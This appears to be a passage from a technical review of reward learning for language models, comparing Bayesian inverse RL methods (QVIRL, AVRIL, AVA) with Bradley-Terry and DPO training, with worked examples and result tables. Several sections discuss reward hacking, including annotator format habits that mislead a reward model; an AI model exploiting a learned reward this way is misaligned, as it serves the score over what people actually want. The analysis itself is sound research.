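QVIRL's ordinary policy came close to the reference. Its risk-averse policy had an expected return 17 points lower, and its gain of 0.7 in the worst tenth was well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. AVRIL's risk-averse policy did better than its ordinary one on all three measures, which suggests that AVRIL's mean reward was a poor guide.

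In a smaller example where the posterior is accurate, risk aversion leads an agent to avoid a square with an unknown reward. The agent can reach its goal by a short cut through that square or by a longer detour. Under QVIRL's mean reward, the short cut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent takes the short cut. If the agent instead plans with the mean reward minus two standard deviations, the short cut's Q-value falls to 2.7, and the agent takes the detour.

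AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions well in the medical tests, where its Q-network chose the treatments. It scored −22 in this test after the researchers discarded the Q-network and planned using the mean of the reward distribution instead. AVRIL trains its Q-network to predict the expert's actions, and those predictions depend only on the differences between Q-values. In the nine-square grid, AVRIL's estimated state values stayed close to zero even though the goal was worth 100, but they still predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations.

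Chan and van der Schaar trained a new policy on AVRIL's reward, and it matched doctors about as well as behavioural cloning did. But the test patients were similar to those in the training records. The policies in the grids could start in any square, so they depended on rewards in squares the expert had never visited. AVRIL can therefore imitate well even when its reward distribution is wrong.

### From grids to screen images

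No reference posterior exists for larger tasks, so the researchers could measure only the policies and their predictions. In spacecraft-landing and motorway-driving tasks, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single set of Q-values. All the methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations of landing or three of driving.

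Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on screen images from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL's scores were close to IQ-Learn's. AVRIL's Pong score varied widely between runs. QVIRL also gave the expert's actions in held-out games a much higher probability than the other methods. In Pong, its log-likelihood was −2.1, against −8.8 for AVRIL, the next best. Part of this advantage may come from averaging over uncertain Q-values, which makes predictions less extreme and so limits the penalty for confident mistakes. If these figures are averages per action, QVIRL still predicted the expert's Pong actions worse than guessing evenly among the game's six actions, which would give a log-likelihood of −1.8.

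Nobody has yet tested QVIRL on a language model. The number of actions would be one obstacle, because Clark's method works through them one by one and needs the covariances between them. Pong's six actions form 15 pairs, while Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, each a possible action, form about eight billion. Using only the action with the highest mean would avoid that calculation, but this is least accurate when several next tokens are about equally good, which is common in text.

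### Choosing the next demonstration

A posterior can also help the learner choose which demonstration to request next. The learner picks a starting state, the expert acts from there, and the learner updates the posterior and picks again. For a language model, the starting state would be a prompt.

An active learner can fail if it requests demonstrations wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a grid containing a jail that the agent can never leave and where every action has the same effect. The expert's actions there are random, so the learner requests every demonstration from the jail and learns nothing.

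Their alternative, Reward-EIG, chooses the state with the highest expected information gain about the reward. It compares a demonstration's probability under one reward function with its average probability across the posterior. In the jail, these probabilities are always equal, so the expected gain is zero. With this rule, the learner found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 versions of the grid.

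A learner that only needs a good policy can ignore some of this information, such as how much better one action is than another when it is certainly better. A second rule, PAC-EIG, therefore favours queries that are informative about whether the current policy takes actions that lose a lot of reward. Bajgar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected number of queries before the policy is probably close to optimal. The bound guarantees that the process ends, but it is too loose to show how many queries to plan for. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 for both the loss and the probability of exceeding it, the bound is about nine trillion. In a grid with 100 squares, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same tolerances within 50 queries.

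*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes another rule, ActiveVaR, which estimates how much the current policy might plausibly lose from each starting state compared with the best policy, and selects the state with the largest loss for the next demonstration. This can be the wrong state to query, because the mistake that causes the loss may come several steps later. ActiveVaR still performed about as well as the rules based on information gain in one set of random grids.

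All these rules need a distribution over Q-values or policies, which AVRIL does not provide. Bajgar and colleagues included AVRIL in their 2026 tests by sampling rewards from its posterior and planning on each sample, which is feasible only in small problems. With Reward-EIG and up to 30 queries, QVIRL learned nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In the spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL did substantially better with Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random queries. QVIRL's uncertainty was therefore informative enough to find useful demonstrations in that task, but without a reference posterior nobody could check whether it was too large or too small.

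## Objectives that learn only the gap between two responses

AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL infer rewards from demonstrations. Most language model developers instead train their reward models on preference pairs, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Cai and colleagues consider this a defect, which is one reason they adapted AVRIL to text. Whether they are right depends on what this loss leaves out and whether demonstrations would supply it.

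### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952. Suppose a person compares two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. If r is the reward function, the probability that the person prefers y₁ is

p = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). To train a reward network, the program takes y₁ as the chosen response and lowers the average of −log p over all pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

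If the chosen response has a reward of 2 and the rejected one 0, then p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With rewards of 102 and 100, the gap is still 2, so p and the loss stay the same.

Adding a prompt-specific constant c(x) to the reward r(x, y) does not change the loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels in the gap between their rewards. The share of pairs that the model orders correctly and its ranking of the responses to any one prompt also stay the same.

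### A reward made from two policies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this cancellation to do without a reward network. The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, the reward minus a KL penalty. If τ (tau) is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

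where π_ref is the starting model, here called the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, and trains the policy directly.

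Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, the rewards are (2, 0, 0), and τ is 1. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.787 and B and C 0.107 each. The log-ratios are 0.86 for A and −1.14 for B and C, so the gap is 2, which matches the difference in rewards. Rewards of (102, 100, 100) lead to the same policy and so the same log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so it loses nothing that the pairs could have determined.

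Comparisons of a single pair leave much of the policy undetermined. If annotators compare only A and B, a policy that writes A with probability 0.12, B with 0.02 and C with 0.86 has log-ratios of −1 for A and −3 for B. The gap is again 2 and the loss is the same, even though this policy mostly writes C, which no annotator has seen. Only pairs that include C could rule this policy out.

### Where the missing constant matters

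Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning mostly don't need the constant. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sets out which other uses of a reward model don't need it either.

| Use of the scores | Effect of adding a constant to all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to a prompt | None |
| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts | None |
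| Keeping the top-scoring 30 per cent of responses across many prompts | Changes which responses remain |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass |

Suppose two responses to one prompt score 2 and 0, and two responses to another prompt score 1 and −1. Keeping the two highest-scoring responses selects one from each prompt. Adding 4 to both scores for the second prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but the same rule now keeps both of that prompt's responses and neither of the first prompt's.

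Developers make this kind of selection when they filter training data. To see how much the constant matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six existing reward models to select 30 per cent of 1,512 responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same but lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

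The model that lost most was trained only on pairs, so its scores contained useful information about differences between prompts even though its training loss does not require any. One network scores all the prompts and cannot set each prompt's constant separately, so some of what it learns about good responses probably carries over from one prompt to another.

Training on ratings is more reliable than training only on the gap between two responses. If the loss is the squared difference between the reward and a human rating, adding a constant to the reward changes the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same 6,667 pairs, five times for each objective.

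| Training objective | Average rating of the selected 30% | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each response | 3.22 | 68.1% |
| Only the difference between the two ratings | 3.16 | 65.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.04 | 66.8% |

The model trained on ratings beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.18 points when selecting across prompts. When each model picked the best of four responses to a single prompt, the advantage was only 0.016 points, well within the margin of error. Part of the 0.18-point advantage may come from the extra detail in a rating, since the model trained on rating differences also selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry model. It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. In a preliminary test, policies performed about equally well whether their training data was filtered with the original scores or the adjusted ones.

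### The charge of ignoring the true reward

Cai and colleagues write that existing methods model the reward difference "rather than directly modeling the true reward from each demonstration" and give no reward until the end of a response. They say both faults can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high learned rewards for responses that people do not want.

A loss that depends only on the gap between two responses' rewards does not determine the level of either reward. Demonstrations don't determine it either, so a method that learns from them must get the level from somewhere else. In AVA, Cai and colleagues' method, the level depends on a prior. Suppose two responses have independent normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the data show that the gap between their rewards is 2. The posterior means are then 1 and −1, even if both responses are excellent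 or both are terrible.

AVA's version for preference pairs also uses the gap between the two responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one, and adds a term that favours a larger difference between their final rewards. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes better use of the data because the model learns from each response as well as from the comparison. This helps if the chosen response is good, but if both are bad, treating the chosen one as a demonstration teaches the policy to imitate a bad response.

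The usual set-up has no intermediate rewards, but a gap-based loss allows them. The Preference Transformer, which Cai and colleagues use as a baseline, gives each step a reward, adds up the weighted rewards and trains on the difference between the two totals. DPO's log-ratio for a response is also a sum of log-ratios for its tokens. The harder problem is that comparisons of complete responses, like demonstrations, do not determine how to divide the reward among the tokens, because potential-based shaping can change the division without changing any comparison. AVA produces a reward for every token, but the division depends partly on its prior and other modelling choices.

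The claim about reward hacking has the weakest support. A missing constant cannot make a bad response score higher than a good one to the same prompt. That happens only if the gap itself is wrong, for example because a confident false answer scores higher than a hesitant true one. A direct test would optimise a policy harder and harder against the learned reward and check whether independent judges eventually like its responses less. Cai and colleagues instead infer a reduction in reward hacking from AVA's accuracy and win rates, which could have improved for other reasons.

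A prior helps with one weakness of the plain Bradley-Terry loss. If annotators always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so no finite gap minimizes it. A prior limits the gap by making very large rewards improbable. But a developer can add the same prior to a Bradley-Terry model, so this is not a reason to prefer demonstrations.

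### Two options or all of them

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence. In both cases, a person picks from a set of options with probabilities that follow the Boltzmann formula. A comparison has two options, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are all the responses the person could have given.

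In the three-response example, an expert with rewards of (2, 0, 0) writes A with probability 0.787 and B with probability 0.107. If we know only that the expert wrote one of these two, the probability that it was A is 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.107), or 0.88, the same as in a direct comparison. This assumes that the presence of C does not affect the odds between A and B.

The two kinds of data still produce different posteriors because they rule out different alternatives. In the table, the three original reward functions have equal priors.

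| Reward function | After a demonstration of A | After A beats B | After A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0): prefers A | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| (0, 2, 0): prefers B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| (0, 0, 0): indifferent | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A demonstration of A is evidence against both B and C. The information in a pairwise comparison depends on which response A is compared with. For example, comparing A with C cannot distinguish someone who prefers B from someone with no preference, since neither would favour A over C.

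*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a similar example with a robot crossing a room. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids a rug. This choice rules out rewards for walking on the rug, but it doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of the same route shows that too, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

That extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this problem in experts who can demonstrate only some of the possible behaviours. If an expert never thought of C, their choice to write A is a comparison with B alone.

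In a preference pair, the developer knows which two responses the annotator compared. The rejected response is a specific example of something worse, often from a language model that makes the mistakes the developer wants to correct. With demonstrations, the negative examples come from the denominator of the likelihood, which is a sum over possible outputs. For a single token, a program can calculate this sum over the whole vocabulary. For complete responses, the sum has too many terms, so the program must estimate it, using responses that nobody has judged as negative examples.

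### Judging is often easier than writing

Annotators can recognise responses that are better than any they could write, so pairs can teach things that demonstrations cannot. This is a stronger argument for pairs than how easy they are to collect, which would not matter much if they only taught the same things as demonstrations.

Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 4, but C is a proof that no available expert could have produced. The experts mostly write A and never write C. A learner that assumes they could have written C will infer that C is worse than A, and more demonstrations will make the learner more certain. If a language model generates C and annotators can follow the proof, they will prefer it to A 88 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward learned from such comparisons can then train a policy to produce better responses than the experts could.

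A reward learned from demonstrations can sometimes do this too. If it captures the features that experts value, such as clarity, it may give a high score to a response clearer than anything they wrote. But that score is an extrapolation, whereas pairs of responses can provide direct evidence about the better responses.

This advantage depends on annotators noticing what makes one response better. For a long proof or a large program, checking an answer properly may take as much skill as writing one.

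### When annotators overlook part of a response

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators who notice some differences between responses more easily than others. The log-odds of a choice equal the true reward gap multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. An even split of votes can then mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few annotators noticed. The Bradley-Terry model fits a small reward gap in both cases.

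This can reverse the learned ranking even if most annotators choose the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, while A's advantages over both are hard to see. The table shows one version of the example, with equal numbers of votes on each pair.

| Pair | True gap | Annotators who choose the better response | Fitted Bradley-Terry prediction |
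|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

No set of three rewards can match all these percentages. The best fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first because B's easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

More votes of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Xing also proved that for any candidate rewards, some combination of attention and habits reproduces the observed choices exactly. A Bayesian prior over rewards cannot resolve this on its own, because these explanations all fit the data equally well. The developer needs extra information about attention, or a way to help annotators notice what they miss.

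Annotators' habits can mislead the reward model without making it fit the data any worse. If annotators favour a familiar format to the same degree in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that preference perfectly as part of the reward. A policy trained on that reward would learn to use the format even where it makes the answer worse. This is a more plausible route to reward hacking than a missing constant, because it makes the reward gaps between responses wrong.

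Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Inconsistencies that no single set of rewards could explain accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and something other than uneven attention may have caused it. The data combine many people and kinds of prompt, and people with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

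Demonstrations avoid part of the problem, because an expert who checks the facts while writing makes the answer accurate, whether or not a hurried annotator would notice. But experts also attend to some things more than others. A Boltzmann likelihood with a single β does not allow for this, so if an expert is careless about dates, the learner will infer that dates matter little.

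## The joint objective applied to language models

Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), by Cai and colleagues, adapts AVRIL to text. It trains a language model and a distribution over rewards together, and every token has its own reward. One version, AVA-d, learns from demonstrations, and the other, AVA-p, from preference pairs.

### From recorded steps to tokens

AVRIL needs a state, an action, the next state and the next action from each recorded step. A written demonstration supplies all four. If the prompt is "The color of the sky" and the demonstrated response is "is blue", the first step is as follows.

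| AVRIL | In text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State s | The text so far | "The color of the sky" |
| Action a | The next token | "is" |
| Next state s' | The text with that token appended | "The color of the sky is" |
| Next action a' | The token after that | "blue" |

The reward for adding "is" can depend on s' alone, because s' contains both the earlier text and the new token. For each token of each demonstration, AVA-d adds up three terms and maximises the total:

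log B(a | s) − KL(q(R | s') ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a') | s').

Here B is the Boltzmann policy.

The first term is the log-probability of the demonstrated token. It is exactly the SFT objective if β is 1 and the Q-values are the raw scores that a language model computes for each possible next token. The second and third terms, which SFT lacks, are AVRIL's prior and consistency terms, with a standard normal prior. The consistency term changes what the language model learns because it depends on the level of the raw scores, which SFT does not constrain.

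SFT already implies a reward for each token. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting and under standard assumptions, SFT is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values. AVA-d adds a distribution around each reward and a prior that favours some rewards over others that fit the demonstrations equally well.

The sum in Cai and colleagues' paper stops just before the last token, which has no next action. Implemented as printed, AVA-d would never train the model to produce the end-of-sequence token, and it would never directly train the reward for the complete response. A simple fix is to set the Q-value after the end to zero, which makes the last token's implied reward equal to its Q-value.

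### One transformer with two heads

AVRIL uses two separate networks. AVA instead adds two small output layers, called heads, to a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At each position in the text, the transformer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The Q-value head turns the hidden state into one Q-value for every token in the vocabulary. The reward head turns the same hidden state into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward.

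This design lets AVA start from a pretrained language model and produce both outputs in one pass over a text. But it also couples the two parts more closely. The prior term, which adjusts only the encoder in AVRIL, also adjusts the shared layers in AVA, so it can change the policy directly.

The equations for the two heads are not quite consistent. The Q-value head must predict the next token from a hidden state that does not yet include it. The reward head uses the same hidden state, but its output should be the reward for that next token. Taken literally, the equations would give "blue" and "green" the same reward after "The color of the sky is". Computing the reward one position later, when the hidden state includes the token, avoids this problem.

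Cai and colleagues also multiply the outputs of both heads by a weight for each position, an idea they take from the Preference Transformer. The weights come from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. If a(i, t) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position t, and the text has n tokens, the weight is

w(t) = (1/n) Σ_i a(i, t).

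A token therefore gets more weight if the rest of the text draws on it heavily. The weights add up to one, so the total reward of a response is a weighted average of the reward head's original outputs and doesn't increase just because the response is longer.

The weights also shrink the differences between Q-values, which is less welcome. In a text of 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.01. With β = 1 and no weight, a token whose Q-value is 10 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces the gap to 0.1, which makes the token only 1.1 times as probable. The network can compensate by producing Q-values 100 times as large, but it then has to learn a different scale for each text length.

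The weight of a token also depends on how much later tokens draw on it, and those tokens don't exist yet while the model is writing. A reward model that scores finished responses can still use the weights, but a policy can't use weighted Q-values to choose its next token, so it would have to generate text without the weights.

The weights also distort the uncertainty. A token that receives little attention ends up with a reward close to zero and a small standard deviation because its reward is multiplied by a small weight, not because the demonstrations provide evidence that the token hardly matters.

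### Turning probabilities into Q-values

Instead of training a new Q-value head from scratch, Cai and colleagues propose to obtain Q-values from a pretrained language model. The Boltzmann formula turns Q-values into probabilities, and they run it in reverse with

Q(s, a) = log [exp(α π(a | s)) / Σ_b exp(α π(b | s))],

where π is the language model's probability for a token and α is an adjustable temperature. They describe this as a "non-strict inversion" and suggest tuning α to find the best mapping.

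No value of α makes it a good inversion, because the formula takes the exponential of numbers that are already probabilities. The gap between two Q-values is α times the difference between the two probabilities, so it can never exceed α. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, and the model is certain of the next one. That token has a probability of 1, and the other 31,999 have a probability of 0. Putting the resulting Q-values back into the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives the certain token a probability of

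e^α / (e^α + 31,999).

This reaches one half only when e^α = 31,999, which means α is about 10.4.

| α | Probability of a token the model was certain of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10.4 | 50% |
| 15 | 99% |

An α of 15 fails when the model splits its probability between tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the formula gives them about 5 per cent each and spreads the other 90 per cent over tokens that had zero probability. With α = 30, the two tokens get back almost all the probability. But if their original probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the first would become about 400 times as probable as the second, instead of 1.5 times.

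The formula also weakens the training signal where the model has most to learn. Suppose a demonstrated token has probability 0.001. The gradient that raises its raw score is 0.999 under SFT, but about 0.001 under the printed formula with α = 1. For a token with probability 0.5, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Training would therefore mostly reinforce tokens that were already likely, and the first term of AVA-d would no longer be SFT.

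Replacing the probability π with its logarithm fixes this. With α = 1, the Q-value is then log π, and the Boltzmann formula returns the original probabilities exactly.

In a smaller change, Cai and colleagues move β from inside the exponential to in front of the logarithm when they substitute the formula. This makes no difference when β = 1, but with any other value β only weights the first term relative to the other two and no longer describes how reliably the expert picks the better token.

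### Which formula the experiments used

It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula. Cai and colleagues refer readers to their code for the details but give no link to it. One of their comparisons suggests a different calculation. They train a new Q-value head instead of reusing the language model's own output layer, which implies that their standard method reuses that layer. The output layer normally produces raw scores rather than probabilities, so reusing it would make the first term ordinary SFT, apart from the attention weights.

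The later paper *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) applies the same objective to distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". It gives the same formula for the Q-values, but its algorithms train the student to imitate the teacher using ordinary log-probabilities or a divergence between the two models' probabilities, so the formula affects only the implied reward.

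The choice of formula changes what the learned reward measures. An example can use the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for "is" and 0.6 for "blue", with Cai and Yuan's settings of α = 1 and no discount.

| Source of the Q-values | Q-value of "is" | Q-value of "blue" | Implied reward of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | −9.47 | −9.77 | 0.30 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.11 | −0.51 | 0.41 |

The printed formula gives almost exactly the difference between the two probabilities, 0.9 − 0.6. With raw scores, the implied reward could take any value, because SFT doesn't constrain their overall level at each position.

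When log-probabilities serve as Q-values, a word's implied reward is higher if the next word is harder to predict, regardless of the quality of the answer. Suppose the model has learned that 60 per cent of the demonstrations follow "is" with "blue" and 40 per cent follow it with another word. The implied reward of "is" is 0.41 when "blue" comes next and 0.81 when the other word does, for an average of 0.57. If the model had learned that every demonstration continued with "blue", the implied reward would be −0.11. This happens because log-probabilities fix the level of the Q-values in each state, which amounts to an arbitrary choice of potential-based shaping.

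The results also depend on the weight λ. Cai and Yuan tested values between 0 and 0.002 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight is this small, the prior dominates the reward distribution. If the reward head can fit each reward separately, an implied reward of 0.30 leads to a fitted mean of about 0.0003 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. This does little harm in distillation, where the aim is a good student. A reward model with the same setting might still rank responses correctly, since the ranking doesn't depend on the scale, but its standard deviations would contain almost no information beyond the prior.

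### Adding rejected responses

AVA-p treats the chosen response in each pair as a demonstration and the rejected one as an example of what the demonstrator would not write. Cai and colleagues define two posteriors, one given the chosen responses P⁺ and one given responses that differ from the rejected ones P⁻. They look for a single distribution q that minimises the sum of its KL divergences from the two. This leads them to maximise a lower bound like AVRIL's, with one extra term:

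E_q[log p(P⁺ | R) + log(1 − p(P⁻ | R))] − KL(q ‖ p(R)).

If p(P⁻ | R) is the probability of writing the rejected responses under the reward function R, then 1 − p(P⁻ | R) is the probability of writing something else.

The sum of the two divergences should contain KL(q ‖ p(R)) twice, because each divergence includes its own comparison with the prior. This bound contains it only once, so strictly it applies to a single posterior that combines both kinds of evidence as if they were independent. In the three-response example, when A is chosen over B, this combined posterior gives the reward function that prefers A a probability of 0.74, while minimising the sum of the two divergences gives it 0.57.

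The combined posterior is the more natural aim, but it gives the comparison extra weight by treating a single choice of A over B as two events, one in which an expert wrote A and another in which an expert wrote something other than B. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, which treats the choice as one event, gives 0.59.

### From log(1 − p) to −log p

The extra term provides no useful training signal when applied to whole responses. If a rejected response has 100 tokens with a probability of one half each, its total probability p is about 10⁻³⁰, so the logarithm of 1 − p is practically zero under any plausible reward.

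Cai and colleagues in effect replace log(1 − p) with −log p, a term that lowers the log-probability of each token in the rejected response. Both terms rise as p falls, but as p approaches 0, log(1 − p) levels off at 0 while −log p grows without bound. The table shows their values for a single token, along with the version that uses the printed Q-value formula.

| Term for a rejected token | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Gain from the reduction |
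|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − p) | −0.0101 | −0.0001 | 0.01 |
| −log p | 4.61 | 9.21 | 4.61 |
| Printed formula, α = 1 | 10.36 | 10.37 | 0.01 |

The original term, log(1 − p), can never exceed zero, so lowering the probability p of an already improbable token gains almost nothing. The replacement, −log p, grows by 4.61 each time p falls by a factor of 100, without limit. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit also stays large. At p = 0.0001, the gradient has a size of 0.9999, compared with 0.0001 for the original term. With the replacement, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence.

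The printed Q-value formula happens to remove this problem. With α = 1, it makes the penalty fall almost linearly with p, so the gain is nearly the same as for log(1 − p). Whether AVA-p pushes rejected tokens down without limit therefore depends on which formula the experiments used.

With ordinary log-probabilities, the behaviour terms for the two responses add up to

log π(chosen response) − log π(rejected response).

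Any opening words that the two responses share cancel out. After the responses diverge, AVA-p lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, including the good ones. If an annotator rejected a long answer because of one false date, training still lowers the probability of all the accurate sentences around it. DPO also trains on a difference in log-probabilities, but unlike AVA-p's behaviour terms, it measures each log-probability relative to a reference model, and its loss flattens out as the gap grows.

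### A higher final reward for the chosen response

Lowering the probability of a rejected response does not necessarily lower its reward. If two successive Q-values both fall from −1 to −11, the implied reward without discounting is zero before and after. With γ = 0.9, it falls by only 1. The consistency term ties the reward distribution to these implied rewards, so it provides only a weak guarantee that chosen responses will score higher than rejected ones.

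To separate the rewards, Cai and colleagues add a term called the Contrastive Expected Return. For each pair, the training program maximises

σ(mean final reward of the chosen response − mean final reward of the rejected response),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the gap into a number between zero and one. The final reward is the one at the last token. Cai and colleagues justify using it alone by citing research which found that a transformer gathers most of its knowledge at the last position.

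This is close to the Bradley-Terry objective, which maximises the logarithm of the same function. Without the logarithm, the term works like a smoothed count of correctly ordered pairs, and pairs that the reward model misorders by a wide margin have little influence. If the rejected response's reward is 5 higher than the chosen response's, the gradient is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for the Bradley-Terry objective. This limits the damage from mislabelled pairs, but it also slows the correction of large errors on correctly labelled pairs.

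Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this term depends only on a gap, which Cai and colleagues criticise in other methods. AVA-p therefore contains two gaps, one between log-probabilities and one between rewards. The prior and consistency terms still apply to each response separately, so AVA-p isn't purely gap-based, but only AVA-d contains no comparison between responses.

Using only the last token also creates a mismatch with later reinforcement learning, which adds up the rewards of all the tokens. Suppose the three tokens of a chosen response have rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the three tokens of a rejected response have rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The contrastive term favours these rewards because the chosen response has the higher final reward. But the totals are 1.2 for the chosen response and 1.6 for the rejected one, so reinforcement learning would favour the rejected response.

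### A small reward model or a trained policy

AVA can serve two purposes. One is to build a reward model. Cai and colleagues start from a small pretrained model, such as the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and train both heads with AVA-d or AVA-p. AVA-d needs only demonstrations, so they also train it on just the chosen responses from a preference data set. They then discard the small model's policy and use the reward distribution to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO.

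The larger model learns to maximise the expected sum of the mean rewards of its tokens. In principle, this gives feedback throughout the response instead of only at the end. But GPT-2 and Llama 2 divide text into tokens differently, so a developer has to match the rewards to the right tokens or add them up for the whole response. The printed objective leaves out the KL penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point.

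The other use is to train the large language model directly, in place of the small one. The same objective adjusts the large model's policy and the reward distribution together, so the developer keeps the trained policy and needs no reinforcement learning afterwards. Cai and colleagues note that this takes less compute but may overfit, and that it does not produce a lightweight reward model for other uses.

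Neither application uses the posterior's width once training is over. PPO receives only the mean of each reward, so it treats two responses with a mean reward of 1 identically, even if one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 3. In direct training, the language model generates text without using the reward distribution. The contrastive term does not use the standard deviations either.

The variance does have some influence during training, because the consistency term divides each squared mismatch by it. For a given mismatch, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 makes the pull on the Q-values 16 times weaker. But Chan and van der Schaar intended the variance for a very different purpose, helping a policy avoid risky actions.

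A developer could try to restore that purpose by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each response's reward before running PPO. However, the reward head gives a standard deviation for each token but no correlations between tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the attention weights, the total reward has a standard deviation of 10 if the errors are independent and 100 if they are perfectly correlated, and AVA's output doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

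## Tests of the joint objective against gap-based training

Cai and colleagues tested AVA both as a reward model and as a way to train a policy directly. AVA usually did better than gap-based training, mostly by small margins. These are early results on small models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on newer ones.

### Models, data and baselines

The main reward models started from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, or BART-base, with 140 million. Another experiment used three sizes of Flan-T5, from 76 million to 783 million parameters. The policy was always the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

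The preference pairs came from three public data sets. In Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful sets, people chose between two chatbot replies, and in OpenAI's Summary set they chose between two summaries. Cai and colleagues trained AVA-d on only the chosen responses, which they treated as demonstrations. They also used two sets that contain only demonstrations: GPT-4's answers to general instructions and GPT-4o's answers to mathematics problems.

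The tests compared AVA's reward models with a Bradley-Terry model and the Preference Transformer. For policies trained directly, the baselines were SFT, DPO and Alignment from Demonstrations (AfD), which builds preference pairs from demonstrations.

### Ranking held-out pairs

Reward accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Guessing would score 50.

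| Data set and starting model | Bradley-Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA-p | AVA-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, GPT-2 | 70.02 | 70.26 | 70.27 | 70.54 |
| Harmless, BART | 68.96 | 71.32 | 72.30 | 70.36 |
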